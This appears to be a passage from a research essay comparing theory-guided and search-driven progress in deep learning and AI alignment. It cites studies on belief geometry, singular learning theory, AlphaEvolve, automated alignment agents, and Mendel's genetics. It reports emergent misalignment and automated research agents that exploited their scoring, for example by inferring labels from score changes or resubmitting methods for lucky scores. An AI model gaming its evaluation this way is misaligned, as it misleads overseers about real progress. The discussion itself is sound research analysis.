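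A probe can also find information that a network stores but doesn't use. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) tested whether a network trained on two machines that respond to each other used the beliefs it stored. They replaced the network's belief about one machine with a belief from a different sequence. The network's predictions moved about 98 per cent of the way to those that Bayes' rule gives for the new belief, so the network was using its beliefs. However, the method did not work well on every process they tried.

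All these networks learned from artificial data. Nobody can calculate the correct beliefs for large language models, so regression has no target, and Shai and colleagues say that researchers need new unsupervised tools. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, built one that groups an autoencoder's features and checks whether each group forms a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. On a toy network with five hidden machines, it recovered all five, with an average R² of 0.61. That score came from the best of many settings, so selection may have raised it. The theory was also still the reason to look for triangles.

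Levinson then applied the tool to Gemma-2-9B, a language model from Google. A group passed the main test if a position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did. Of 13 promising groups, 5 passed, while none of 3 randomly assembled groups did. This is weak evidence, because if 5 of the 16 groups were going to pass regardless of type, there would be a 29 per cent chance that all 3 random ones would fail.

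Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, created training data that falls between toy data and real language. A language model wrote ordinary text while a program pushed the model's activations in one of eight unrelated directions. The program changed direction from time to time, always to a neighbour on a ring. A small transformer trained on the text learned to track the current direction. It also seemed to arrange the eight directions in a ring, which was clearly visible in PCA.

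That picture was misleading because the activations still contained traces of the previous direction, which was always a neighbour of the current one, and this alone would produce a ring. When Jerpelea used only text from before the first change, the ring disappeared from the PCA plot. He then looked specifically for a circle by comparing all 2,520 possible orders of the eight directions around it. The true order fitted best, which would happen by chance once in 2,520 times. In two control networks, the true order ranked near the middle.

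Specifying the order of the ring takes 11.3 bits, but knowing it in advance saved almost no time, because a script could check all 2,520 possible orders. The useful guidance was to look for a circle after the standard plot had stopped showing one. Such guidance may matter more in real language models, where the shape might not be flat. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes curved surfaces in a language model's activations that reflect its beliefs about the mean and spread of a series of numbers, and a flat projection could distort these surfaces.

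### Stages of training

Singular learning theory makes a different claim to guidance. Its supporters say it led them to a quantity that shows when a network reorganises itself during training. The theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, concerns Bayesian learning, in which data make some settings of the weights more probable than others. With n training examples, the theory ranks regions of settings mainly by

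n × loss + λ × log n,

where lower is better and λ, the learning coefficient, measures complexity. A simple solution can therefore beat a more accurate one until there are enough data. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) adapted λ to describe the neighbourhood of one particular setting of the weights.

The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how fast the volume of good weight settings shrinks as we demand a lower loss. Suppose a network has two weights, and its loss is w₁² + w₂². The settings with a loss below ε form a disc with an area of πε, which is proportional to ε¹, so λ is 1. If the loss is only w₁², the second weight doesn't matter and the good settings form a strip. Its area is proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2.

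In ordinary statistical models, λ is half the number of parameters, as *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) explains. In neural networks it can be much lower, because many changes to the weights make little or no difference.

Two losses can have the same curvature at the bottom but different values of λ. For example, a loss of w⁴ has λ = 1/4 and a loss of w⁶ has λ = 1/6, but both have zero curvature there. So the theory does give researchers a reason to make a different measurement from the usual one.

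Nobody can calculate the volume for a realistic network, so researchers estimate λ. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) gives the formula

estimated λ = nβ × (average loss at nearby settings − loss at the current setting),

where a random process picks the nearby settings, favouring those with low loss, and β controls how strongly it favours them. In plain terms, one disturbs the weights slightly and measures how much worse the network gets.

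*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracked this estimate during training and divided the process into stages wherever the estimate levelled off. In a small language model, the stages matched changes in what the network could do. It first learned which token tends to follow which, then common longer phrases. Later it developed induction heads, which continue a sequence by finding an earlier copy of it in the text.

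In a second network, trained on regression problems, the estimate fell substantially during two late stages while the loss hardly changed. Measures of curvature missed most of the boundaries between stages in that network. The estimate therefore added information beyond the two obvious baselines, loss and curvature.

But researchers already knew about induction heads and had tests for them. Someone could have run those tests at every saved point in training and seen most of the same changes in the language model. Researchers used the estimate to decide when in training to look, and relied on the older tests to identify what had changed. There is better evidence that the theory guided researchers in the work on attention heads, where they calculated a version of λ for each head separately and found a previously unidentified circuit (a group of components that work together on one task).

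A stronger test would compare two teams with the same saved networks and computing budget, only one of which has the estimate. The other would have loss curves, curvature and a crude substitute for the estimate, which adds random noise of a fixed size to the weights and records the rise in loss. Engineers have long used such noise to judge how sensitive a network is, without needing singular learning theory. The theory would earn counterfactual credit if the team with the estimate found more real changes, or found them sooner.

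### Does the estimator measure what the theory names?

A commenter under *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* suspected that the estimates may be far from the true coefficient. This is a reasonable worry, because the theory defines the coefficient at a minimum of the loss, and a network partway through training usually isn't at one. The estimate also depends on how far the random process may stray. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes choosing a range wide enough to cover the current minimum but too narrow to include its neighbours. That choice requires judgement because nobody can see where the minimum ends.

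The estimator does well on networks whose exact coefficient is known. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* tested it on networks with up to 100 million weights and no activation functions, so exact values were available, and the estimates were accurate. Exact values also exist for some tiny networks. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), the coefficient is 7 for a network that arranges its features as a pentagon and 8.5 for a hexagon, which fixes three more parameters that each add a half. These cases make a gross error in the method unlikely, but they can't show that it works for a transformer in mid-training.

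Even a perfect estimate would leave a gap between the theory and practice, because the theory describes Bayesian learning and engineers train networks by gradient descent. A defender of the theory in the same discussion accepts that it doesn't yet explain why trained networks do well on new data. He expects the Bayesian probabilities to determine much of what gradient descent does, but says this work hasn't been done yet. Another commenter doubts that the terms in the formula above are the largest ones when a network has far more weights than it needs.

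These doubts bear more on whether the result supports the theory than on whether the theory guided the research. If the estimate shows real changes in a network, researchers can use it whatever it measures.

### Findings nobody was looking for

Some well-known findings did not come from any theory. Researchers at OpenAI discovered grokking, the late jump in performance on new data, when they left small networks training on arithmetic for far longer than they intended.

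Emergent misalignment was also a surprise. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that language models trained to write insecure code became malicious in unrelated conversations, for instance saying that AI should enslave humans. The researchers came across this while following up earlier work on whether models can describe their own behaviour.

In both cases, anyone who looked at an ordinary output, such as a test score or a reply, could see the result. Accidental discoveries like these become more likely as people run more experiments, so a theory that predicts something equally visible may save little time. A belief about a hidden state is harder to find by accident, because someone has to calculate it before they can look for it.

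A theory can still guide research after an accidental discovery. In a small example, Piotrowski and colleagues found a fractal they had not expected. The theory deserves credit for guiding them to the experiment with two attention heads, but not for guiding them to the fractal.

### Guidance from a false theory

In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot worked out a limit on how much work an engine can get from heat. He treated heat as a fluid called caloric, which nothing could create or destroy. He thought caloric drove an engine by falling from a hot place to a cold one, as water drives a mill wheel. Caloric doesn't exist, but Carnot correctly concluded from this account that the best possible efficiency depends only on the two temperatures, not on whether the engine uses steam, air or anything else.

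Carnot's theory even led to an effect that nobody had noticed. In 1849 James Thomson used it to predict that pressure lowers the freezing point of water by about 0.0075°C per atmosphere. His brother William, later Lord Kelvin, confirmed this in the laboratory the following year. Someone trying things at random would be unlikely to find such a small effect, so the theory saved a lot of searching even though it contained a basic falsehood.

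A theory can therefore guide researchers well without being true. As the arithmetic of the 32 candidates showed, it can be worth following even if it is usually wrong. Thomson's success was still evidence that the theory was partly true, because a theory with no truth in it probably would not have given the right size for the effect. The prediction relied mostly on the part of Carnot's argument that rules out perpetual motion, which Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson kept when they rebuilt the theory without caloric in the early 1850s.

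The same distinction could apply to singular learning theory. Suppose the crude test with random noise marked the same stages of training as the estimated coefficient. The stages would still be real, and the theory would still deserve credit for leading researchers to look for them. But the stages would be little evidence for the theory's account of learning, because a test that doesn't depend on the theory would have revealed them just as well.

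## Does the record of search beating theory settle the matter?

A sceptic could accept that theory guided some good experiments and still object that search wins in the long run in AI. The best-known argument of this kind is Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which concludes from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", because computing keeps getting cheaper.

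He gives four main examples. In 1997 a chess program beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching deeply on special hardware, while most computer-chess researchers were working on methods that used human understanding of the game. Twenty years later, search and learning from self-play overtook Go programs built on human knowledge. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical methods beat programs that drew on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learn from images replaced methods that looked for edges and simple shapes.

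In each case, Sutton says, researchers build what they know into a program, which helps at first and is satisfying. Progress then stalls, and a method that makes better use of computing overtakes theirs. He accepts that the two approaches need not conflict in principle, but says that time spent on one leaves less for the other.

Sutton criticizes building in knowledge of a subject, such as chess or speech, not theories of training. μP, for example, contains no knowledge of language or images, and it helps engineers train larger networks, which Sutton recommends. The winning methods in his examples also drew on mathematics. The speech systems used hidden Markov models, which come from probability theory, and Sutton notes that modern vision networks still have convolution and certain invariances built in.

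Sutton goes further in one passage, saying that we should stop looking for simple ways to think about the contents of minds, such as space, objects and symmetries. His reason is that these contents are too complex for people to build in. That reason doesn't apply to Shai and colleagues, who trained an ordinary network and examined what it had learned, although the passage taken literally would count against looking for belief fractals in transformers. At most, it is a reason to expect that simple shapes will be harder to find in networks trained on real-world data.

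The claim that theory of any kind is wasted effort therefore needs the further premise that search can also find the learning rules and research ideas that theorists hope to derive. Sutton's examples can't establish this, because people designed the learning methods in all of them. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) gives it some general support with Nguyen's observation that successful results in AI typically come from experiment and not from confirming a prediction. But the best evidence comes from recent work in which machines did the designing.

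### Learning rules found by machine

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. People usually design the rule for these adjustments. In *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind used a second neural network, the meta-network, to define the loss that the agent is trained to reduce. The meta-network starts out random. A large population of agents trains with this loss in many different environments, and a gradient calculation then adjusts the meta-network so that agents will learn better. The agents also make extra predictions with no assigned meaning, so the process can discover what is worth predicting.

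Oh and colleagues discovered the first rule, Disco57, by training on 57 Atari games, then tested it on two collections of games not used in that training. For a second rule, Disco103, they added those collections to the training and tested both rules on three other games that were new to both. They report that the discovered rules beat or competed with the best existing algorithms on several benchmarks. The rules also improved as the researchers increased the number and variety of environments, which Sutton would have predicted.

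This is strong evidence that search can design learning rules. It is weaker evidence about theory, because the rules that search beat did not come from theory alone. Oh and colleagues describe those rules as products of trial and error, guided by experiment, theory and intuition.

Comparisons that seem to favor search also need checking for other differences between the algorithms. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) tested how well Disco103 adapts when a simple ball-catching game suddenly reverses the effect of the agent's actions. After the reversal, Disco103 led DQN, an older hand-designed algorithm, by 0.516 in average normalized score. But both algorithms learn partly from a store of past experience, and the stores differed in capacity. When Luo matched the capacities, DQN led by 0.090. When Luo emptied the store at the moment of the reversal, DQN led by 0.315.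 So the apparent advantage came from how long the algorithms kept old data, not from a better learning rule.

Disco103 did win other comparisons, scoring 0.939 against DQN's 0.769 in a version of the game that never restarts, but it lost in a tracking task, 0.731 to 0.964. Disco103 is a network with no stated assumptions, so Luo had to find these strengths and weaknesses by experiment rather than infer them from the rule.

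*RLDISCOVER* (2026) describes a system that used a language model to improve reinforcement learning algorithms. It reports a median gain of 39.8 per cent on 17 tasks over the researchers' own version of SAC, a standard hand-designed algorithm. The gains vary a lot. In one simulated running task the score rose from 302 to 647, well outside the spread between runs. In a task with a four-legged robot it rose only from 3,733 to 3,786, a gain much smaller than the spreads of 516 and 822. The size of the gains also depends on how well the researchers tuned SAC, as with any baseline that researchers run themselves.

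### Does the credit belong to the search?

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that searches for better programs. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), its two main components are a language model, which proposes changes to programs, and an evaluator, which scores the results and is typically supplied by the user. The language model then works from some of the better programs in the next round.

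One of AlphaEvolve's tasks was to find ways to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers, using as few multiplications as possible. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), it matched the best known result for 38 of 54 sizes and improved on it for 14. For four-by-four matrices of complex numbers, it found a method that needs 48 multiplications. The previous record was 49, set by applying a 1969 method by Volker Strassen twice. Applying the new method repeatedly to N-by-N matrices takes work that grows as N^2.792, compared with N^2.807 for Strassen's. Theorists had gone much further on what is possible for very large matrices, proving long before that exponents below 2.4 can be reached, but their algorithms are far too cumbersome to use.

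Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested whether such systems need their complexity. They compared ShinkaEvolve, an open system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two simple methods on nine mathematical problems. One method asks a language model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The other shows the model a random selection of its earlier working programs and asks for more. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem. The first matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and the second on six.

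The second method also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four problems, probably with a smaller budget. It was far behind on another problem, finding how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, while the simple methods found one of 438.

In 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar had already found that random search was competitive with elaborate methods for designing neural networks automatically. Such results show that much of the credit given to a clever search method belongs to something else. They don't directly favour theory, since random search uses even less theory than those methods do.

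Gideoni and colleagues found that much of the credit belongs to whoever sets up the problem. One of the nine problems is to make a certain bound as low as possible. All the methods, including AlphaEvolve, lowered it from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then reformulated the problem so that the programs searched a larger class of functions in a form that was easier to optimize. With the same $20 budget, the simple methods and ShinkaEvolve all reached 0.3482, an extra improvement roughly twenty times as large as the first.

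Hints also affect how well a search performs. ShinkaEvolve's standard instructions for packing circles into a square include expert advice, such as where to put the larger circles. With this advice, it found the best packing it was known to reach in all three runs, but with minimal instructions it did so in only one of three. If only the search gets such hints in a comparison, it will get credit for what the experts knew.

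Both search and theory have produced optimizers, the rules that turn the slopes of the loss into changes to the weights. A program search at Google found one called Lion, while Simon and colleagues count Shampoo and Muon among the theoretically motivated ones. Comparing them with equal tuning would show which is more useful, but it would be a poor test of the theory behind the winner. Simon and colleagues say it is still unclear why some optimizers work better than others, including why Muon beats plain gradient descent on language models. If theory led someone to Muon, it deserves credit for guidance, but Muon's success is weak evidence for a theory that can't yet explain it.

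### AI agents as researchers

The best evidence for the objection within AI alignment comes from language models that carry out the research themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the problem of training a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

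score = (student's accuracy − weak teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy after training on correct labels − weak teacher's accuracy).

If the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time and correct labels would bring the student to 80 per cent, a score of 0.23 means the student is right 64.6 per cent of the time, and a score of 0.97 means it is right 79.4 per cent of the time.

On a task about which of two chat replies people prefer, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 hours of combined working time and at a cost of about $18,000.

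The budgets were not matched, and the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they were in effect tuning on the test. Trying their methods on other tasks and models is a fairer measure. The best method also worked on mathematics and programming tasks, while another worked on mathematics but failed on programming. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production system, the score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they applied the method badly, but they also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the data and models they were found on.

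Chen, Wen and Kirchner used a stricter design in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026). Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each kind, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They had to describe each method in a short paper, which nobody could change after seeing the result. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics chip. Chen and colleagues scored each method on several public benchmarks, rejected it if it damaged the model's general abilities, and kept another benchmark hidden from the agents.

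The best methods closed between 26 per cent (sycophancy) and 96 per cent (reward hacking) of the gap between the untreated model and a perfect score. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the score on the hidden benchmark. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers wrote proposals covering seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The best agent method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. That is 32 hours of work for a team of five agents, which would cost about $130 in language model fees, not counting the graphics chips. Eight hours of a researcher's time would cost $1,200 at the study's rate.

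Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct comparison, because the researchers never saw how their ideas performed and could not revise them. The agents could do both, and their result is the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores had random errors of two percentage points, the winner would look about five points better than it was. The experiment mostly compares proposals made without feedback to a search that had plenty. Still, someone who only wants a good score on these benchmarks now has an easy way to get one.

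These agents began by surveying the research literature and mostly stayed close to it, so they are not a theory-free baseline. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods followed an approach from a 2023 paper. Against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, they used a finding from interpretability research that one direction in a model's activations largely controls whether it refuses. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey from a run on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent, although they tried each condition only once. The agents in the earlier study used probability theory to estimate which of the weak teacher's labels were wrong. Agents of this kind search among published ideas, so an earlier theory can share the credit for what they find.

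But the studies also give evidence against the view that human insight must guide the search. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a researcher's proposal and 30 without one, and the two groups did about equally well. This resembles a comparison of teams with and without a theory, except that the proposals were ideas for training methods and both groups had access to the same literature. Wen and colleagues found that giving each agent a different, loosely defined direction helped, but many specific ideas that sounded principled did not work.

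### Which questions have a score?

Every success in this record depended on a score. A chess game has a winner, a matrix multiplication program is either correct or not, and a benchmark gives a number. King (2026) similarly notes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that people generally choose the problem, the data and the measure of success for systems that predict things such as protein structures. The main reply to the objection is therefore that search works only where somebody has a score they can compute and trust.

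A search that tries enough candidates will find flaws in the scoring as well as good solutions. Wen and colleagues' agents discovered that the most common answer to a mathematics problem is often the right one, so they could label answers without using the weak teacher. They also worked out correct labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking how the score changed. The researchers had not foreseen either exploit. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same method to try for a lucky score.

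A search can pick a poor candidate by chance, even when nobody cheats. Gideoni and colleagues looked at searches for the best way to combine several calls to a language model on competition mathematics. Each candidate's score came from only three passes through the problems. On new problems, the winners did worse than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, separate crisp research tasks, where experts can agree on whether an answer is right, from fuzzy ones, where they may not. The hardest are fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is wrong in systematic ways. Alignment has questions of all these kinds:

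| Question | Available score | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Can a weak teacher train a strong student? | Share of the gap recovered | Needs correct labels, which would be missing in the real case |
| Does a method reduce a known failure, such as sycophancy? | Benchmarks and simulated conversations | May not reflect behaviour in real use |
| Does a method reduce a very rare failure? | Failure rate | Ordinary testing costs too much |
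| Is a model telling us what it knows, when we can't check? | None that people can trust | Human judges may reward convincing errors |
| Does all the evidence together show that a model is safe? | None before deployment | Errors in the evidence may be related |

The agents' best results come from the first two rows. Another version of the paper by Chen and colleagues includes this limit in its title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

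When failures are rare, a score that exists in principle may be useless to a search. Suppose a model does something catastrophic once in a million requests, and agents test 150 methods on 10,000 requests each. Even if none of the methods had any effect, all but one or two would get a perfect score. A method that doubled the danger usually would too. Telling a rate of one in a million from two in a million takes about ten million requests per method, or 1.5 billion for the whole search. Chen and colleagues accept that without a benchmark their agents have nothing to optimize. They suggest research on estimating very small risks accurately enough for agents to work on reducing them.

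Theory might help to supply that missing score. The Alignment Research Center's method is an attempt at this, and in random networks it has estimated the probabilities of events much too rare to measure by sampling. If it also worked on trained models, theory would make search more useful, and the two could share credit for the results.

The last row of the table is harder. Suppose two safety tests each miss a dangerous model one time in ten. Both will miss it one time in a hundred if their errors are unrelated, but may miss it as often as one time in ten if they share a blind spot. Bowkis and colleagues argue that it is difficult to judge how closely errors are linked, and that it would be harder still if copies of one AI system had produced all the evidence. In most sciences, later experiments expose a mistake like this, but in alignment, people might discover it only after they had deployed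 a dangerous model.

This reply to the objection has a limit, because theorists need scores too. If nobody can measure whether a model is safe, a theory that implies it is safe can't be checked directly. But a theory can still offer a chain of reasoning whose assumptions people can test separately, in cases where measurement is possible. Researchers tested μP's assumption about alignment between weights and inputs this way and found that it fails during most of training. A method found by search can also be tested in easy cases, but it gives much less indication of where it will stop working.

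Bowkis and colleagues consider training agents on research tasks that people can check and relying on them to do equally well on tasks that people can't. We would have to predict how what a model learns in one setting carries over to another before we could trust that plan. This is close to the question of why trained networks do well on new data, which LawrenceC thinks theorists are far from answering. So the lack of a score on these tasks is a reason to want a theory, but not evidence that existing theories are good enough.

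### When search produces theory

The contrast between search and theory also weakens when a search produces laws or proofs. King describes an early example, a series of programs called BACON, which searched measurements for ratios, products and differences that stay constant. In Boyle's law, for instance, the product of a gas's pressure and volume stays constant at a fixed temperature. BACON could rediscover the form of several well-known laws this way.

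A law found this way, like a scaling law, is still a fitted curve until someone derives it from something more general. Adam, a robot that King and his colleagues built to study yeast genes, came closer to theorizing. It stored background knowledge and competing hypotheses as logical statements, chose and ran experiments to distinguish between the hypotheses, and revised its confidence in each. King credits Adam with being the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge by itself.

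Computers can find proofs as well. King traces this to the Logic Theorist, a 1950s program that proved mathematical theorems. Nguyen notes that current AI systems can solve research-level mathematics problems.

A proof is still theory if a machine found it by trying many ideas. Its truth depends on the argument, which people or a program can check line by line. That also makes proofs well suited to search, because the check is a nearly perfect measure of success. Only part of a theory of deep learning could be checked this way. A program could check a theorem about infinitely wide networks, but someone would still have to measure whether real networks behave as the theorem assumes.

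If AI systems can do this, human theorists may wonder why they should bother. Simon and colleagues consider the objection that AI will understand itself before we do, and give three answers. First, theory is already useful and will become more so. Second, AI is unlikely to solve deep learning theory suddenly and by itself, so the next breakthroughs will more probably come from scientists who work with it. Third, anyone who cares about safety will want people to oversee AI systems, and a theory that people can understand would be a start.

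In *Quick Paper Review*, LawrenceC calls this the weakest of their replies to critics, mostly because of a disagreement about how useful current theory is. That disagreement affects only the first answer. The second answer is a forecast, and the evidence from AI agents is mixed. In both alignment studies, people chose the problems and how to score them, but Chen and colleagues' agents did about as well when they weren't given a researcher's idea to start from.

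The third answer, which doesn't depend on either of these points, is that people who oversee an AI system need a theory of it that they can follow and check. A high benchmark score doesn't provide one. But an AI system could discover the theory instead of people, as long as people could understand it well enough to notice if it were wrong. Wen and colleagues say they can still understand their agents' ideas, but they expect this to change if researchers reward agents only for results. They suggest training agents to keep their work understandable.

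## Should a theory lose credit because another route would have worked?

If people can check a theory, that is a reason to value it even when a search gets the same score. A funder could object that this reasoning makes theory too easy to excuse. On this "marginal view", a theory deserves credit only for the difference it makes, because the money and people behind it could have gone elsewhere. If a sweep would have found the same learning rate in the same week, paying the theorist made no difference to the result.

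On the intrinsic view, it doesn't matter that a sweep could have reached the same result, because a theory's truth and how well it explains its subject don't depend on what other people could have done. A surveyor could have measured the long side of a right-angled triangle with a tape, but that doesn't make Pythagoras's theorem less true or less illuminating.

A theory may explain more while predicting slightly worse. A commentary from APS Physics describes how Colen, Vitelli and colleagues used machine learning to study a system in which a shock front forms. One term in their model made its predictions slightly less accurate than those of other learning methods, but it captured physics near the front that had been missing. Their conclusion was solid because they traced the term to its source in a separate physical model. The lower accuracy was a drawback and would not by itself have supported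 their model.

### Where the two views conflict

Suppose Ada's theory and Ben's sweep both give 0.3 for the initial weights. A manager deciding whether to hire another theorist needs to know the theory's counterfactual credit, while an engineer deciding whether to rely on it for the next network needs to know its evidential credit. If the theory is well supported but saved nothing over the sweep, the engineer can still rely on it, and the manager can believe it without hiring another theorist.

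Some of the remaining disagreement comes from comparing only the numbers. Ben's sweep reached the same number as Ada but doesn't explain it. If the laboratory wants the explanation, the sweep is not another way to get it, and Ada deserves credit even on the marginal view.

A second route also lets us check the result. Suppose there are ten possible factors. Ben's sweep picks the right one nine times in ten and Ada's theory eight times in ten, and their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the wrong factors. When they agree, they are right 99.7 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for Ben's sweep alone. This works only if Ada didn't know Ben's answer.

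The views do conflict when a true theory explains something everybody already knew how to do and never changes a decision. Such a theory has value on the intrinsic view, but on the marginal view it has value only if somebody wants the explanation for its own sake. No experiment can settle this disagreement, because it is about what research is for.

But defenders of a theory usually add that a true explanation will be useful later, when conditions change or somebody wants to alter the system. That is a claim about the difference the theory will make, so people who hold the marginal view can fairly ask for evidence.

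### Mendel's peas and the cross nobody had shown the networks

A test set usually comes from the same source as the training data, so when a theory and a baseline tie on it, we learn that they are equally good at predicting more data from that source.

*Position: Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery* (McCormick, 2026) illustrates the problem with a simulation of Gregor Mendel's experiments. Mendel crossed peas that had round yellow seeds with peas that had wrinkled green ones. The offspring all had round yellow seeds. When he crossed these hybrids with each other, all four combinations appeared, in a ratio of about 9 round yellow to 3 round green, 3 wrinkled yellow and 1 wrinkled green. He explained this by proposing that a plant carries two hereditary factors for each trait and passes on one of them at random. A single factor for round or yellow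 is enough to make the seed round or yellow.

The ratio alone could arise without any of this. In McCormick's rival story, nature tosses two weighted coins for each seed. One comes up round three times in four, and the other comes up yellow three times in four. Since 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16, the coins give the same ratio, and counting more seeds from the same cross would never show which story is right.

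A different cross would distinguish Mendel's rule from the coins. If a hybrid is crossed with a wrinkled green plant, which has no factors for round or yellow to pass on, each seed's shape and colour show which factors it got from the hybrid. Mendel's rule then gives 25 per cent for each of the four types. The coin tosses don't depend on the parents, so they still give 56 per cent round yellow.

McCormick trained 60 small neural networks, which differed only in their random settings, to predict the type of seed from the appearance of the parents. Their data came from 6,000 simulated seeds of the hybrid-with-hybrid cross. He then tested the networks on the new cross. Even those whose loss on held-out seeds was within 0.01 of the best made different predictions, and on average they put nearly half the probability on round yellow.

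Another 60 networks learned from four kinds of cross, each labelled, including the new one. The best of these networks predicted 26 per cent for each of the two round types and 24 per cent for each of the two wrinkled types, close to Mendel's 25. McCormick measured disagreement by adding up how far a network's four probabilities were from the group's average, and the typical figure fell from 0.095 to 0.029.

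The improvement is less impressive than it looks because these networks had trained on the same cross he tested them on. They may have learned only its proportions, without anything like Mendel's rule. The first 60 had trained on only one pairing of parents, so they could not have learned how the parents' appearance matters. The experiment does show that accuracy on one cross can be useless for predicting accuracy on another.

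The disagreement among the first group's networks was also a poor guide to their error. They gave round yellow nearly a half instead of a quarter, which makes the total error almost 0.5, about five times the typical disagreement. Anyone who took their rough agreement as a sign of reliability would have been misled.

Mendel's theory correctly predicts the result of the new cross without any data from it. A gardener could get the same answer by making the cross and counting a few hundred seeds, so for this cross alone the theory saves about a season. But Mendel studied seven traits. If plants inherit them independently, there are 3⁷ = 2,187 genetic types and about 2.4 million possible crosses between them, all of which the theory covers. A learning algorithm wouldn't need to see every cross either, so the fair baseline is one trained on a varied selection of them.

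### Interventions and limits

Predicting how a system will respond to a change is harder than predicting what it does when left alone. According to *The Causal-Neural Connection*, a neural model that matches all the observations of a system is not, in general, guaranteed to predict the effects of interventions. Nineteenth-century observers could predict disease from foul smells because filth produced both, but this didn't tell them whether getting rid of the smell would help. McCormick recounts that much of the everyday evidence fitted both bad air and germs. Telling them apart took other evidence, such as comparisons between water sources during cholera outbreaks.

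The belief states in small transformers are a similar case. When Ehrlich and colleagues swapped one belief for another, they used the theory to work out what the network should then predict, which they could not have learned from a probe's accuracy score.

Explicit assumptions can also show in advance where a theory will fail. Mendel's 25 per cent holds only if the factors for shape and colour pass to the offspring independently. Factors close together on a chromosome don't, so a breeder who knows this can check whether the two factors are close together.

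This benefit isn't automatic, though, because people with a good theory can be wrong about where it applies. Early followers of Mendel saw that traits such as height vary continuously instead of falling into distinct classes, and took this as a sign that such variation isn't inherited. In 1918 the statistician Ronald Fisher showed that Mendel's theory could account for these traits, since many inherited factors with small effects would produce continuous variation.

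### Economic models on unfamiliar gambles

Economics is a harder test, because methods that don't use theory often outperform it there rather than just match it. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* lists bargaining outcomes, risky choices, and people's future jobs and wages among the things that learning algorithms can now predict better than classic economic models.

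*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this advantage carries over to new groups of people. It used data on 44 groups from 14 papers. Participants had said how much guaranteed money was worth the same to them as a gamble with two possible prizes. Each group supplied between 72 and 8,906 valuations.

The researchers tested two theories. In expected utility theory, people weight the value they place on each prize by its probability. The version tested had one adjustable number. Cumulative prospect theory, which scored 95 per cent for completeness in Fudenberg and colleagues' earlier work, had four adjustable numbers. The atheoretic methods were a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and kernel regression, which relies on similar gambles in the training data.

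When the training and test data came from the same group, each method that used no theory beat both prospect theory and expected utility theory in 38 of the 44 groups, but the margins were small. On average, prospect theory's error was 1.06 times as large as the random forest's, and expected utility theory's was 1.21 times as large.

Andrews and colleagues then fitted each method to one group and tested it on another, for every possible pair. Some groups are harder to predict than others, so they scaled the errors:

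normalized transfer error = error after fitting to the old group / lowest error any of the methods gets when fitted to the new group.

A score of 1 means that nothing was lost by using the old group's data.

| | Prospect theory | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Average error within a group, relative to the forest | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Normalized transfer error, 5th percentile | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Normalized transfer error, 95th percentile | 2.62 | 6.42 |

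The two did equally well in the easiest transfers. The theory's advantage was that it avoided the worst errors. If new groups come from the same population as these 44, the error for a new group should fall between the two percentiles at least 81 per cent of the time.

Peculiarities of each group that the forest had learned can't fully explain why it did worse than the theories when the gambles changed. Thirty of the groups came from a single study in 30 countries, which used nearly the same 27 gambles everywhere. Among those groups, the theories and the atheoretic methods had almost identical ranges of transfer error, so a change of people harmed all the methods about equally.

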